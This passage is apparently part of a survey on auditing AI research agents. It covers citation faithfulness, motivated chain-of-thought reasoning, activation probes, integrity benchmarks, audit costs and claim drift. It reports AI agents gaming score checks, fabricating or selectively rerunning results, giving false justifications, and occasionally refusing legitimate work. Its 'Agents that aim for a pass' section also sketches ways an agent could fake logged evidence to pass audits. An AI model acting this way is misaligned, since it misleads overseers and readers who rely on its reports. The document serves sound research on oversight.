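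Auditors can settle some cases with less work by checking logs, which show when an agent cited a page it never opened, as two models often did in the study of smoothing. In systems with several agents, the last one may rely on its input even though the report doesn't rely on its cited sources. Hirsch and colleagues traced one claim that didn't come from the cited page. A searcher had made it up, and the researcher and orchestrator then passed it on accurately.

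### What removing a source can show

A simpler test is to delete one source at a time. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) did this in *ProvenAI* for a question about whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Removing one of the cited sources made little difference to the output, while removing any one of seven uncited sources changed it noticeably.

This is a single example, and the scoring partly explains the result. The program counts changes in wording as well as in substance. It also sets the threshold for "influential" at the median for each question, or at a fixed minimum if that is higher. Unless the minimum applies, at least half of the sources count as influential, however small their effects.

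An agent may have used a source even if the source's measured influence is small. For example, if two documents name Berlin as Germany's capital, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and so does removing both if the model learned the fact in training.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Plant words from the claim in another source | Matching words can attract a citation | Whether the original citation was faithful |
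| Change a fact in every source | The model kept its answer against the sources | What it relied on when sources and memory agreed |
| Remove a source | The output depended on that source, given the others | That a source with no measured effect played no part |

When a model could have answered from either memory or a source, there may be no definite answer as to which it used. Examining the model's internal state can help. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of its internal state from one run to the other to see which parts controlled citing. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the parts that mattered most.

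The researchers conclude that a shortcut running in parallel to answering can determine whether a model cites. Amplifying the parts of the model involved restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers, which is consistent with this. But each document in the main experiment was only one short sentence. On questions that needed several documents, the model cited exactly the right set in 0.1% of cases, and amplification raised this only to 2.4%, so the finding may not explain how models cite in longer reports.

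None of these tests transfers easily to a deep research agent. The tested models had one to ten passages, whereas an agent with web access could find the original fact on another page, so an auditor would have to serve it altered copies of every page that contains the fact. Many claims also contain no number to change. Abbas and colleagues could test about 70% of the answers to short factual questions but only 16.5% of the longer explanations.

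### Do stated reasons drive the decision?

Research agents usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and overseers read it to find out what an agent is trying to do. As with citations, the problem is that a stated reason can be good without being what led to the decision.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to have a preference and then instructed it to act against that preference. The model learned always to favour the safe option in one version of the experiment, the risky option in another, the immediate reward in a third and the delayed reward in a fourth. In a fifth, it learned to comply with harmful requests. Each version went through ten rounds of training. Howe and Carroll then tested each model on new questions, giving it a list of principles that required the opposite behaviour.

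The models increasingly followed their training and reinterpreted the principles to fit. One question offered a good sword now or a legendary one in a year, and the principles required choosing the greatest long-term benefit. A model trained to prefer immediate rewards chose the good sword, arguing that the legendary one might disappoint and that "I may not even need it in a year". A model trained to be cautious was told to maximise the potential payoff, and claimed that a guaranteed modest reward was the highest on offer.

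Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate how genuine the reasoning was. Its ratings fell during training, as they should have, but the judge was hard to calibrate. With one set of instructions, it missed about 20% of the motivated reasoning, which the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro identified correctly. With another, it labelled too much reasoning as motivated. After one round of training towards safe choices, the trained model still obeyed the opposite instruction almost 60% of the time, but the judge rated only 45% of its reasoning as mostly genuine or better. Two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused to score most of the responses to harmful requests.

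In a few cases, the reasoning also persuaded the judge that a wrong answer was right. In the sword example, Flash-Lite called the model's argument "a reasonable interpretation" of the principles. When the judge saw only the answer, it correctly marked such answers as wrong. An auditor can therefore check the conclusion against the rule before reading the agent's justification.

The set-up encouraged rationalisation because, in the four versions about choices, the instructions first asked the model what it wanted to do and then how each principle supported that choice. Howe and Carroll report that motivated reasoning also increased without the first question, but by less. They also doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on data that conflicts with its later instructions. The experiment shows that training can produce fluent false justifications, but it doesn't measure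 how often ordinary training does so.

### Signals inside the model

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. They gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. Each model answered every question without a hint and again with hints towards each option. A hint might be an opinion attributed to an expert, an answer inserted as if the model had already given it, or a tag marking an option as correct.

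The researchers labelled the model's reasoning as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and as aligned with the hint if it would have chosen that option anyway. They then trained probes on the model's internal activations to tell the two apart. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano the question, the hint, the full reasoning and the answer. For two kinds of hint, they left out reasoning that openly mentioned the hint, since those cases are easy.

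Probes that read the activations after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. Probes that read them before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. In a harder test, the early probes had to distinguish the motivated cases from all others, including those in which the model later resisted the hint, and they reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82.

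In one case, Qwen answered A without a hint and B when a tag marked B as correct. Its reasoning supported B without mentioning the tag. GPT-5-nano flagged no problem, but the probe scored the answer 0.954 for motivated reasoning.

A separate probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. For Qwen on one dataset, the probe was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, near chance in the middle and 95% accurate at the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer, even when the hint never appears in its written reasoning.

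The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same datasets and hints, while GPT-5-nano is a small model that had only instructions. A stronger model might close some of the gap. The probes may also be detecting something simpler than motivated reasoning, such as uncertainty about the answer, since an uncertain model is more likely to follow a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features the probes use.

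These tasks are also very different from research. Each question has four or five possible answers, the reasoning runs to at most 2,048 tokens, and a single rerun without the hint shows what the model would otherwise have chosen. A research agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and its conclusion can vary between runs even without any pressure, so one rerun would not show what caused a particular conclusion. The immigration experiment with opposing beliefs was closer to real research, and there the bias showed only in a comparison between groups of agents. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which an outside auditor of a commercial agent won't have.

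### Knowing the rule and following it

An agent may also state a sound principle and then break it in its work. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* presents IntegrityBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can classify research misconduct, reason about the ethical course of action, and make sound decisions about actual research material. Its 36 paired tasks cover three fields and four stages of research, with five levels of pressure to misbehave. Under the strongest pressure, 18 versions of leading models got about a third of the decisions wrong, and neither larger models nor models that reason better were reliably safer.

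Recognising misconduct and avoiding it were largely separate abilities. Models that misclassified the requests did at least as well on decisions about the material as models that classified them better, scoring 85.7 compared with 79.4. If these scores are percentages of correct decisions, the models that classified better still decided wrongly about a fifth of the time. Whether an agent states a principle correctly is therefore weak evidence of whether its paper follows it. Open pressure led models to go along with misconduct, while subtle changes in context more often led them to refuse legitimate work.

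Claude Code seems to have ignored its own decision rules in the social-science experiment. In Epoch AI's experiment, Claude Fable 5 recognised that it was rerunning in the hope of a lucky score but barely mentioned the reruns. Either agent would probably have answered well if an auditor had asked it about good practice. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) instead tests how a model behaves by giving it files and a task that contains a dilemma, without any cue that the test is about integrity.

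### Does faithfulness matter if the evidence supports the claim?

Whether an agent relied on the sources and reasons it gives matters very little for a single claim that a reader can check. Human researchers often remember a fact and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody objects if the reference supports it. Similarly, the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how its author found it. Requiring agents to give only the sources and reasons they relied on would mean rejecting some good claims with no benefit to the reader, and tests of what an agent relied on are less reliable than comparing the claim directly with its source.

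The argument weakens when a conclusion depends on which evidence the agent chose to cite. Suppose ten studies have tested a treatment that doesn't work, and each had a 20% chance of a favourable result by luck. If an agent picks three of the studies at random, the chance that all three are favourable is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If it has already decided that the treatment works and searches for three favourable studies, it has a 32% chance of finding them, because it needs only three of the ten to be favourable. Both reports could cite the same three studies accurately, but the second gives a reader much less reason to believe in the treatment.

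An auditor can correct for selective reporting by searching for studies the agent left out, without knowing the agent's motives. This search has to go beyond the report's sources, and it may never find results that exist only in the agent's discarded analyses. The auditor could use evidence that the agent fixed its conclusion early to decide where the extra search is most worthwhile.

Faithfulness also matters for keeping a report up to date. If a journal retracts a paper, a user might rerun the agent with the corrected source and expect the conclusion to change. An agent that relied on its memory might instead repeat the old claim with a new citation.

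The difference is greatest when someone uses an agent's reasons to predict what it will do next. An operator who believed the cautious model's explanation would think it accepts the principle of maximising payoffs and only misjudged one choice. The operator might then trust it with the next decision, where it would probably choose the safe option again. Action oversight depends on such predictions, so false reasons can undermine it directly. A claim audit of a finished report can usually ignore the agent's reasons, so its verdict is a poor guide to how the agent will behave on the next project.

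## What does a claim audit cost, and can agents be built to make it cheaper?

In one study, a machine audit cost $3.20 per paper in model calls, or $14.40 if it also ran an experiment, and a person then spent about 25 minutes on the review. Agents can make audits cheaper by recording the evidence for each claim as they work. But most measurements come from the developers of such agents, and there is little evidence about what happens when agents start trying to pass the audits.

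### Why checking has to be cheap

If an agent can write a paper faster than anyone can check it, readers must either ignore most of its papers or trust them unchecked. Rasheed and colleagues therefore require that checking take far less effort than producing the work. The reviewer may use only the report, the cited sources and a structured record that links claims to evidence. An agent fails this requirement if the reviewer has to repeat its experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from logs.

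The ban on repeating experiments seems too strict. Rerunning an experiment is one of the strongest checks available. It takes little compute when the program runs in seconds, but becomes a problem when the original experiment took days.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) points out that checking prose takes a lot of work, for AI systems as well as for people. The task gets harder as it grows from comparing one claim with an abstract to comparing a whole paper with its code and data.

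The order of the checks also affects the cost. *From Output Quality to Auditability* gives the example of an agent that reports a score of 58.1 on a set of mathematics problems, up from 52.3 for the baseline. Both numbers are correct, but the baseline's score comes from a different version of the test set, so the gain of 5.8 points means little. A reviewer who reruns the method pays for an experiment, gets 58.1 again and misses the mistake. If the agent had recorded which data each score came from, a simple program could have found the mismatch before the rerun.

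### What audits have cost so far

The most complete figures come from *FactReview*, whose system checks a paper's claims against the literature, the derivations and the code, and runs the code where it can. Ten master's and doctoral students reviewed 36 papers. Three different students reviewed each paper: one without help, one with a report from the coding agent Codex, and one with a report from FactReview.

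| | Minutes per paper | Known problems found per paper | Minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 95.6 | 5.6 | 17.1 |
| With Codex | 33.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| With FactReview | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.6 |

At 24.8 minutes per paper, even the fastest of these reviews would take 413 hours for 1,000 papers, or about ten working weeks. If a reviewer's time is worth $50 an hour, each review costs about $21 in labour, which is more than the machine's share of the cost.

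The comparison probably overstates FactReview's advantage. The list of known problems started from claims that FactReview's own software had extracted, although annotators corrected the list and added to it. The timing also left out how long the systems took to prepare their reports. Some of the time saved may come from reviewers trusting the report. Participants rejected about 15% of the FactReview judgements they checked on problems that the human reviews had missed, so a reviewer who accepts everything will pass on some errors.

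Running code raised the cost of FactReview's audits much more than it improved their results. FactReview completed at least one experiment for 14 of the 28 papers with code, and got a result that bore on a claim for only 8. When it did not run code, the share of faulty claims it marked as supported rose from 6.5% to 8.0% on these 28 papers. Leaving out the literature search did more harm, lowering the share of problems it found across all 300 test papers by 14.6 percentage points. Execution might be more useful if papers came with working code.

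Other audits have cost far less or far more, depending on the question. MiniCheck, a small verifier, compared claims with documents for less than a hundredth of a cent per claim. To test for selective analysis, Miao and colleagues spent about $100 on 60 agent runs for one question, and Gunsilius and colleagues needed 640 reruns for one finding.

### A log of actions and a record of claims

Auditors spend much of this effort looking for the evidence behind a claim, so better records should save money. The best-known standard for such records is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium. It describes entities (such as datasets or reports), the activities that used or produced them, and the agents (people or programs) responsible.

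Rasheed and colleagues also want a claim-level record, which is the network of sources, reasoning and claims that underlies their four measures. The table compares the two for the white-roof report's claim that white roofs do not raise heating bills.

| | Log in the style of PROV | Claim-level record |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Used, produced, responsible for | Supports, contradicts, refines, is a prerequisite for |
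| Entry for the claim | The agent opened a study of heating bills, then wrote the report | A passage in the study, on higher bills in a cold city, contradicts the claim |
| Main use | Retracing how the agent made the report | Judging whether to believe the claim |

A source entry in the claim-level record includes the relevant excerpt, so the auditor doesn't have to search a whole paper. The two kinds of record are compatible, and Rasheed and colleagues treat PROV as a foundation.

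Such a record may be expensive to build and maintain. Rasheed and colleagues argue that programs could check it in milliseconds per claim, and that similar structures have saved money on other tasks, but they did not measure the cost of a real audit with and without one. The saving also depends on the links being right, because an auditor who has to recheck every link gains little.

A claim-level record can also make repeat audits take less work. *ClaimGarden* describes a system for molecular biology that links each claim to a specific version of its evidence and rechecks the claim when the evidence changes. In a demonstration, the system narrowed one claim in response to updates to protein structure databases. It also blocked a claim that presented a predicted structure as an experimental one.

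### The path of one number through ScientistOne

ScientistOne, the agent built by Meng and colleagues, creates such links while it writes. Its best result on one problem, cutting the cost of moving data between clouds, was 618.08. Lower is better, and the published human solution scored 626.24. A number like this passes through seven steps on its way into a paper:

1. A scoring program runs the agent's solution, and the result goes into a log.
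2. The agent drafts an outline of the paper and attaches a tag to each factual claim. The tag for this number points to a line in the log or an entry in a score file.
3. A program that uses no language model checks that the tagged file exists and that the headline score matches the best run.
4. A language model looks for faults that the program can't detect, such as an unfair baseline or an exaggerated conclusion. The agent then rewrites the outline to fix the problems from both checks. Steps 3 and 4 can run twice, and the agent abandons the draft if too few claims have support.
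5. The agent writes the paper section by section and again tags every sentence that contains a number.
6. Another program compares the number in the sentence with the tagged line of the log and the three lines on either side. It allows a difference of up to 5%.
7. A language model corrects or deletes the sentences that failed and removes the tags. The agent releases the paper only if no serious violation remains.

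In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) passed the comparison in step 6. Most of the 12 failures were harmless, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". But the same program had already screened the drafts, so a high pass rate is unsurprising. Re-running the submitted code gives better evidence, and Meng and colleagues reproduced all 12 scores they tested this way.

The 5% tolerance is loose for results this close together. The agent's 618.08 is only 1.3% better than the human 626.24, so step 6 alone would accept either number in place of the other. Step 3 should prevent this for the headline score, but not for every smaller result.

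Claims in words get a weaker check. When a sentence describes a method, the program looks for overlap between that sentence and the tagged part of the log. One paper still described a search guided by a language model, although its code was an ordinary routing program that never called a language model. Vague praise such as "near-optimal" also got through. Step 7 removes the tags, so an outside auditor needs the tagged draft as well as the finished paper.

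### What free mechanical checks catch

*VeriLoop* tests how much an audit can check before calling a language model. One of its programs looks for each reported number with at least three decimal places in the agent's logs, and flags those that are missing or have the wrong sign. Another searches the code for suspicious patterns, such as a hard-coded score, invented data that replaces a missing file, or a choice based on test results. These checks take milliseconds.

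VeriLoop tested them on 16 workspaces, which are folders containing an agent's code, logs and draft report. Nine were clean and seven had a defect, which its developers had planted in five cases. Language models then audited each folder three times, and the table gives their majority verdicts.

| Auditor | Defective workspaces blocked (of 7) | Clean workspaces blocked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks | 5 | 2 |
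| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| Codex | 7 | 0 |
| Mechanical checks and Codex, where either can block | 7 | 2 |

Sixteen workspaces are too few to estimate a catch rate reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the mechanical checks' catch rate runs from 36% to 92%, and even Codex's perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 65%. The developers had also seen these 16 workspaces before they finished the mechanical rules.

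One of the five catches was an accident. The checks blocked a report that gave total sales as 720.591 when the monthly figures added up to 720.587. They would have blocked the report even if the total had been correct, because they couldn't match 28 other numbers that the agent had converted to millions of dollars.

The developers also changed one workspace's label from defective to clean after an internal review. The workspace contained a confidence interval that did not appear in any log, but according to the report, the agent had calculated it from 25 errors in 10,000 tests. The new label is reasonable, but under the old one the mechanical checks would have caught six of eight defects with one false alarm, and Codex would have missed one of the eight.

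The developers later tested the same rules, unchanged, on 18 reports on new tasks. The rules wrongly flagged only 2 of 289 numbers. None of those reports had a defect, so the test does not measure how many defects the rules catch on new material.

### Which errors mechanical checks cannot see

The mechanical checks missed two defects. In one workspace, a script calculated the error for each segment of the data but divided by the size of the whole sample instead of the size of the segment, so every error figure in the report was wrong even though it matched the log. Claude Sonnet also missed this mistake in all six of its readings, three of which included a summary by the agent. In the other workspace, the numbers were right but didn't fully support the conclusion.

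Mechanical checks can also miss a number that is real but comes from the wrong experiment. VeriLoop ignores numbers with fewer than three decimal places, and 6 of the 18 new reports contained no number precise enough to check. One of the two false alarms came from ordinary English, because the report said "1.4598 percentage points below" and the log recorded −1.4598.

Mechanical checks are therefore most useful for saving money. If their results were final, Codex would need to read only 9 of the 16 folders, but two sound projects would be wrongly blocked. The developers recommend automatically blocking a report only for suspicious code, which caused no false alarms in either test, and passing the flagged numbers to the model auditor as hints.

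### Measuring how far claims drift

An agent may plan to add a component to an existing forecasting model, replace the whole model while coding, and then report the score as if it had tested the added component. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this claim drift, an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its sources, code or experiments. A change of plan is not drift if the agent updates the claim to match.

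Their agent, XCIENTIST, keeps the source passages behind each idea and a written contract for each experiment, which lists the baseline, the changes to test and the files the agent must produce. The audit checks three links: from source to idea, from idea to code, and from experiment to conclusion. For each link:

Audit claim drift rate = (claims with a confirmed mismatch + claims the auditor can't verify) / all claims that need the link

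Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other agents on three tasks, giving the auditor the same budget for each agent. XCIENTIST's rate was the lowest in all nine comparisons, ranging from 3.6% to 16.7%, while the other agents' rates ranged from 10% to 100%. The formula combines two very different outcomes, so the totals are easier to interpret when the two are reported separately. A claim can appear more than once in the table if it needs more than one link.

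| Agent | Links checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) |

Within the fixed budget, the auditor confirmed no more drift in EvoScientist than in XCIENTIST, and nearly all of the difference between them came from missing evidence. The auditor could settle 93% of XCIENTIST's links but only about half of those from the other three agents. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable links. It cleared most of them but also found more mismatches, mainly in the other three agents.

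These figures are some of the best evidence that an agent's design can make an audit cheaper. The DiscoveryAgent audits also suggest this, since weaker auditing models did almost as well as a strong one when the record was well organised. But Wang and colleagues built the winning agent, XCIENTIST. Each agent was also audited on its own claims, and XCIENTIST had about three times as many links as any other agent, so its claims may have been smaller and easier to check.

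The labels are also uncertain. When people reviewed 20 of them, they kept 14 and changed the other six to "supported", usually after finding a record that the automated audit didn't have. A high drift rate may therefore mean only that the auditor couldn't find the right files.

### When a second model's review helps

A second review by a different model might catch what the first reviewer misses, but it costs more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Most of the tests compared reviews by other companies' models with reviews by the model that had written the material.

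| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| The writing model, in two new sessions | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| The writing model in a new session, and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |

The mixed pair found clearly more errors. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as the mixed pair, 76 of 145 compared with 82, on the items where both could be scored. That difference could be due to chance, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap reviewer from another company, did no better than the writing model. Asking the writing model to review its work again in the same conversation gave the worst results.

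The type of material also seems to matter. On code, the model that wrote the material, reviewing it in a new session, had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (41% vs. 37%), but on tutorials its F1 was much lower (25% vs. 42%). Reviewer models from other companies sometimes flagged real features as nonexistent, which happens when a model's knowledge is out of date.

None of the material was a research report, and a program matched each review to the errors it had found, without a human check. The writing model's results ranged from 29 errors to 56 across runs. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, so two favourable reviews are weak evidence that a paper is sound.

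### Agents that aim for a pass

An agent that has to pass an audit may learn to meet the formal requirements without supporting its claims any better. It could write a script that prints a chosen number, save the output as a log and tag the number with the correct log line. It could also round its numbers until a checking program ignores them, or weaken its conclusions until they are trivially true.

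The closest evidence comes from agents that optimised a task score. Meng and colleagues varied how many solutions ScientistOne could test at each point in its search. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. The scoring program counted rows and characters but didn't check whether values stayed in their columns, so scrambling them could raise the score. With 4 tests at each point, an auditor flagged almost none of the solutions for gaming the score, compared with about 50% with 8 tests and about 70% with 20. Each setting had only one run, but more optimisation gave the agent more chances to find the loophole.

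DeepScientist and AI-Researcher also found this trick. The ScientistOne paper that used it passed the audit that ScientistOne's own developers had designed, because only one of five judges objected.

Re-execution is a good defence against invented numbers, but it would not have caught DeepScientist's scrambled solution, which gave the same score when the auditors ran it again. To catch such a problem, an auditor needs to compare the code with the purpose of the task, which usually takes a person or a capable model.

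Unseen checks are harder to game because the agent can't prepare for them. They can also take little work. Suppose an auditor reruns a random tenth of the results in a report, and a rerun always exposes an invented result. An agent that invented 20 results would escape detection 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). One that invented a single result would escape 90% of the time, so random checks are much better at deterring habitual fabrication than at catching a rare invented result.

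A separate auditor can read the files directly instead of relying on the agent's account of them. In *VeriLoop*, adding the agent's summary did not change any of the majority verdicts by Claude Sonnet or Haiku. That is mildly reassuring, but a test on 16 workspaces could easily miss a small effect, and the agents had not been trained to write persuasive summaries.

Some evidence also suggests that checks during writing improve more than a paper's form. An automated peer reviewer that was not part of the audit gave ScientistOne's papers an average of 4.5 out of 10, compared with 1.9 to 3.4 for the other four agents. But the reviewer ran on a Gemini model of the same generation as the agents, and it judged the papers mainly on their text. A direct test would train an agent to pass one claim audit, then check its reports with a different audit it had never encountered. ScientistOne, VeriLoop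 and XCIENTIST used their checks to screen or revise work, but none ran this test.

### Requiring logs and code

Most of these savings depend on the auditor having the agent's files. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated research. Ding and colleagues propose a checklist for reviewers that covers code, random seeds, execution traces, the rule for selecting results, the check for novelty, and where people intervened. Each item includes the failure it guards against and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. Ding and colleagues found a reported method for checking novelty in only 38% of the 24 systems they surveyed.

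Both proposals are recommendations and have no force until a journal or conference adopts them. The Agents4Science conference has taken a step toward this by publishing an automated code audit of a submission.

A useful rule would have to cover data, trained models and raw outputs as well as code. FabScore could not settle most of the claims in the accepted Agents4Science papers, although all of those papers came with code, and Shen and colleagues had to exclude far more repositories for missing data or models than for missing code. An agent can easily save most of these files while it works, but an auditor may be unable to recreate them later.
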